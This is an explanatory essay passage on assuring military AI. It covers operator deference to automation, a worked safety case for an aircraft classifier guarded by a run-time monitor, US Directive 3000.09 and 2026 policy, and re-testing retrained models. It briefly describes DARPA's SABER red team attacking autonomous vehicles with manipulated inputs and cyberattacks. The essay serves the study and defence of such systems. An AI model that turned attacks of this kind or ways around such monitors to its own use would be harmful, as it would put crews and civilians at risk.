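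Someone who reads four words a second can read 28 words in seven seconds if they look at nothing else. A ten-line proof with eight words per line takes 20 seconds to read, so even CLARA's short explanations may be too long to read when deciding whether to engage.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat advice that takes too long to understand as a failure of the system. In their air-traffic example, controllers given such advice may ignore the aid or follow it blindly. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, cite research showing that time pressure and heavy workloads make people more likely to defer to a machine, and argue that a formal veto does not amount to meaningful control. They suggest that teams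 train with their own AI system in realistic exercises to learn in advance when it is unreliable.

Designers can also arrange for people to do most of the checking when they are not in a hurry. Specialists can read a full rule list or decision tree before an operation, which is a major advantage over a black box that gives explanations only after a contact appears. During the operation, the display can show the one or two facts that determine the answer, so that an officer who sees "no reply" can ask another unit about the aircraft. Investigators can read the full proof afterwards.

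According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator may work with a very good system for years without seeing it fail, and then approve its first serious mistake. Testers can measure how much protection a hurried approval provides by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the crew catches.

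## Turning proofs and tests into a decision to field a system

Whoever approves a system for service has to judge whether the evidence, taken together, is enough. That evidence may include a proof about the monitor, test results for the classifier and a report on how crews performed in exercises. An assurance case is a document that makes this judgement easier to check. It states a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the argument and evidence for each. When the main claim is about safety, the document is a safety case, which British defence standards require suppliers to provide.

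### An assurance case for a contact classifier

Suppose a ship has a learned classifier that labels aircraft, and a run-time monitor between the classifier and the crew's display. If the radar places an aircraft in a civil air corridor, the monitor replaces any "hostile" label with "unknown". The main claim is that on this summer's patrol, the crew will see a "hostile" label for fewer than one civilian aircraft in 10,000. With invented numbers, the case could look like this:

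| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never passes on a "hostile" label for an aircraft that the radar places in a corridor | Machine-checked proof about the monitor's code | Proof |
| The radar places fewer than 1 in 100,000 corridor aircraft outside the corridor | 300,000 checks against known positions, with no errors | Tests |
| Outside the corridors, the classifier labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian aircraft "hostile" | 3,000 test aircraft, with no errors | Tests |
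| At most 5 per cent of civilian aircraft fly outside the corridors | Last summer's traffic records | Measurement, plus judgement that this summer will be similar |
| The test aircraft resemble those the ship will meet | Review by officers who know the region | Judgement |
| One in 10,000 is an acceptable rate | The commander's decision | Judgement |

A wrong "hostile" label can reach the display if the aircraft is outside the corridors and the classifier makes a mistake, or if the radar misplaces an aircraft that is inside one. The rate is therefore at most

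0.05 × 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.00006,

or 6 in 100,000, which supports the main claim. The two test results each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent.

The proof reduces the number of clean trials needed from about 30,000 to 3,000, because without the monitor the developers would have to show a rate of one in 10,000 for the classifier alone. The drawback is that the crew will see "unknown" for any real attacker that flies along a corridor.

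The judgements are the weakest part of this case. If fighting breaks out and airlines reroute their flights, 30 per cent of civilian aircraft might fly outside the corridors. The bound would then rise to 31 in 100,000, three times the limit, although the proof would still be valid and no test result would have changed.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts look for ways a system could be unsafe. An earlier military example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger.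 The people who prepared the Nimrod's actual safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

One remedy is to record doubts next to each claim. Specialists call these doubts defeaters. John Goodenough and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute built a method around them, and Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby included them in an approach called Assurance 2.0. For the claim that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian aircraft, the record might include these doubts:

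- The claim may be false, because another ship's crew saw the same classifier label a crop-spraying aircraft "hostile".
- The evidence may be poor, because the 3,000 test aircraft came from only 40 days of recordings.
- The conclusion may not follow from the evidence, because the recordings date from peacetime and pilots fly differently near a war.

The team then answers each doubt with new evidence, changes the system, or leaves the doubt open for the person who approves the system to accept or reject. This makes weaknesses harder to hide, but a team that already believes in its system can fill the record with harmless doubts. People outside the project who have a professional interest in finding faults are more likely to raise difficult ones.

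DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, is meant to provide such people by building a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy, for AI in military systems. The team would use physical tricks, manipulated inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare in combination against autonomous ground and air vehicles due to enter service within one to three years. DARPA reasoned that researchers had demonstrated many attacks in laboratories, but nobody knew how much risk they posed in operations. A pattern that fools a detector in stored images might fail on a dusty vehicle filmed from a moving drone. The announcement described goals and methods but gave no success rates for the attacks, so it cannot yet be used to resolve doubts in an assurance case.

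### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on approving autonomous weapons. The first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had separate enclosures on testing and on senior review. The 2023 revision requires "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from its operator. Engineers could enforce much of this last requirement with a monitor and prove that the monitor works.

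Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before "formal development" (a procurement stage unrelated to formal proof) and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that someone will monitor changes in its environment and input data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves incorrectly.

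The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from the senior reviews but not from the testing rules. These groups include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other objects. The exemption for defensive weapons seems to cover most uses of Patriot, which mistakenly killed three aircrew in 2003. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a stand-alone decision aid, even if an officer relies on the aid's advice to fire.

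The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. This resolves the earlier puzzle of the system that is safe because it never fires. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds. It also does not mention mathematical proof, so a developer may use one as evidence but does not have to.

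Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a statement that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, summarises a provision that would require that Congress receive the reasons for any waiver within 30 days.

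### The directive at the end of 2026

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the policy "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief, he cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were mine-hunting vehicles in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The interceptor is a good example because it would leave people little time to decide. The mine-hunting example is weaker, since the directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

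In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text by 3 September, with annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The memorandum also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. This standard is demanding because most tests and proofs cover only the conditions that developers anticipated. Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods of testing and verification, parts of which may be classified. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance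 to rapid adoption.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's defence bill would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably.

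The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials from four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But an assurance case that relies on monitoring in the field is weak if nobody has arranged that monitoring.

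### Aviation standards and British defence policy

Civil aviation has the most experience of approving software that lives depend on. Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have worked on a joint standard for machine learning through their committees G-34 and WG-114. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. The first edition is meant for networks that engineers train and freeze before use, so it would not cover a network that kept learning in flight.

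A supplement to DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. In 2023 the European regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace published a study of how similar methods could support approval of learned components.

The United Kingdom's policy is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout defence, including decision aids. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) turns five ethical principles, including reliability, into duties for project teams and makes a senior officer in each organisation responsible for them. It does not require mathematical proof for approval.

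In 1991, an interim British defence standard made formal methods, including proofs, compulsory for safety-critical software. One of the first projects to follow it was SHOLIS, a naval decision aid that advises crews on when helicopters can safely operate from a ship. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), Steve King and colleagues reported roughly 150 proofs about its specification and 9,000 smaller proof tasks for its code. They found that proofs about the specification were substantially more efficient at finding faults than the best phase of testing. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence switched to a standard that lets suppliers choose their own evidence.

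SHOLIS had no learned component, so it does not show that a general requirement for proof would work now. Nobody could meet such a requirement for an image classifier, because the property "recognises civilians" has no formula. It would be realistic to require developers to prove only the monitor and the code that issues commands, and to give a reason for any part they leave unproved, but none of these policies requires that much.

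### The National Academies on machine learning

The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) advises the Department of Defense on software in general. Its chapter on machine learning warns that a code review provides little evidence that a network is safe, because training sets the parameters that determine its behaviour. The report also notes that formal proofs can be hard to scale to large networks.

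It made no recommendations on how to use machine learning, because the technology was changing too fast for specific advice. It found that assurance practices for software written by people also apply to software with learned parts, and it recommended that the under secretary for research sponsor a further study.

That finding is easy to accept for an assurance case as a whole, which needs claims, arguments and evidence whatever the technology. It is less helpful for the classifier itself, where, as the committee explains, reviewers learn very little from one of the most common practices. The committee's general advice to prefer automatically verified evidence to documents checked by hand is more useful, especially for systems that change often.

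### What a retrained model does to earlier evidence

Suppose the classifier's developers retrain it on new recordings. The radar tests and the proof about the monitor still hold, because neither depended on the classifier. Everything established for the old network is in doubt for the new one, including the test record, any robustness proofs and the calibrated thresholds. Crews may also have learned when not to trust the old version, but the new one may fail in different situations.

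A verifier can repeat a robustness proof overnight, but collecting another 3,000 test aircraft may take months. Proofs therefore have an advantage over tests for systems that change often, even though proofs cover fewer properties.

Engineers can also carry over part of the old test record. When the new network makes a mistake, the old one either made the same mistake or gave a different answer. Therefore

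P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(the two disagree).

Engineers can measure how often the old and new networks disagree without knowing what the aircraft really were. If both networks give the same labels for 30,000 recorded aircraft outside the corridors, they disagree in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Since the old network's error rate was below 10 in 10,000, the new one's is below 11 in 10,000.

But developers usually retrain a network to change some of its answers. Suppose the old and new networks disagree about 600 of the 30,000 aircraft, or 2 per cent. The simple bound is then more than 2 per cent, which is far too high. However, experts need to identify only those 600 aircraft. If they find none that the old network got right and the new one got wrong, the retraining caused no new errors in the sample, and the bound of 11 in 10,000 applies again. As with any test, the recordings have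 to resemble what the ship will meet.

The directive requires new tests after changes, to check that important safety features have not degraded. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. It does not say how to measure "substantially", though a limit on disagreement could serve as a measure. The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, so it encourages changes that make old evidence out of date.

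A September 2026 memorandum on anti-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This prevents needless repeat reviews when two services buy the same radar. But the rule is circular for a retrained neural network, because the services may need a review to find out whether retraining created new risk.

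Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, proposes running two models side by side. One controls the system while the other learns, and the second takes over only after it has met set criteria. Camacho works for a company that sells software-testing tools, so he has an interest in promoting continuous testing, but the arrangement is sensible. It would also let testers count how often the two models disagree, with almost no extra work.

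### Whether delay costs more than error

The sums involved have made the dispute over how much evidence to demand more urgent. For 2027 the department requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields uncrewed systems. That is more than 240 times the 2026 figure of $225 million. Congress had not settled the overall defence budget by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

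Those who favour speed argue that people also die in every month without a working system. A base without an automatic defence against drones remains vulnerable while testers finish their work, and an opponent who fields such systems first may win battles. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In his anti-drone memorandum, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, new targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

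Advocates of stronger assurance reply that the pressure to move fast is greatest where mistakes are hardest to stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a vehicle that depends on a radio link would be useless, but jamming also means nobody can call the vehicle back. The group wants Congress to require certification before the department awards a contract, because a system is much harder to withdraw once it is in service and users depend on it.

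Both sides are right that their error costs lives, so the comparison can be made explicit. Suppose a system would save two lives a month, and six more months of testing would therefore cost 12. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would one day bring down an airliner with 290 people, and that the tests would find it half the time. The tests then save an average of

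0.1 × 0.5 × 290 = 14.5 lives,

so they are worth the delay. If the chance of such a fault were 1 per cent, they would save only 1.45, and the commander should field the system now. The right amount of testing thus depends heavily on the worst thing a system could do. A jammer that brings down small drones over an empty desert needs much less than a missile battery near an airport.

This calculation gives every life equal weight, but delay tends to kill soldiers, while faulty systems often kill civilians, who have no say in the decision. No one knows the chance of a hidden fault before testing, and a department that measures success by the number of systems in service has an incentive to assume that chance is low.

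Speed and assurance also conflict less than both sides suggest. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had joined a rapid procurement scheme with technology that was not ready, which delayed delivery. Poor testing arrangements cause delays too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes how Air Force officials struggled to get data on a new training aircraft in time. Better access to data would make testing faster and more thorough.

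Some failures originate outside the software. During the Iran war, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An estimated 120 children died. The reports do not establish that AI chose the target, and further testing of a classifier would probably not have corrected an outdated database entry. An assurance case for a targeting aid therefore needs a claim about how recent the aid's data are, and a named person who must check it.

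Porter and colleagues suggest fielding systems in stages when they are too dangerous to test live and too complex to simulate well, an approach they compare to the training of junior doctors. The armed forces would first field only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with more authority. The classifier could start by labelling ships for a crew that identifies each one independently, and the navy would compare the answers. Each stage would produce evidence from real operations before the next one began. The approach works poorly for rare emergencies, because years of patrols may not include an attack.

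For most systems, this gradual approach is better than waiting for complete evidence or fielding everything at once, but it needs people to examine the records. Money need not be the obstacle, since one per cent of the $55 billion request would be $550 million, more than twice the autonomous warfare group's entire budget for 2026. But in February 2026, only three of the ten approved posts were filled in the division that helps the department's staff apply its principles for responsible AI.

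The testers' independence matters as well as the numbers. The Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. It could test new systems quickly and with knowledge of how units really use them. But the organisation that most wanted a weapon would also judge whether it was ready, which is how confirmation bias gets into an assurance case.
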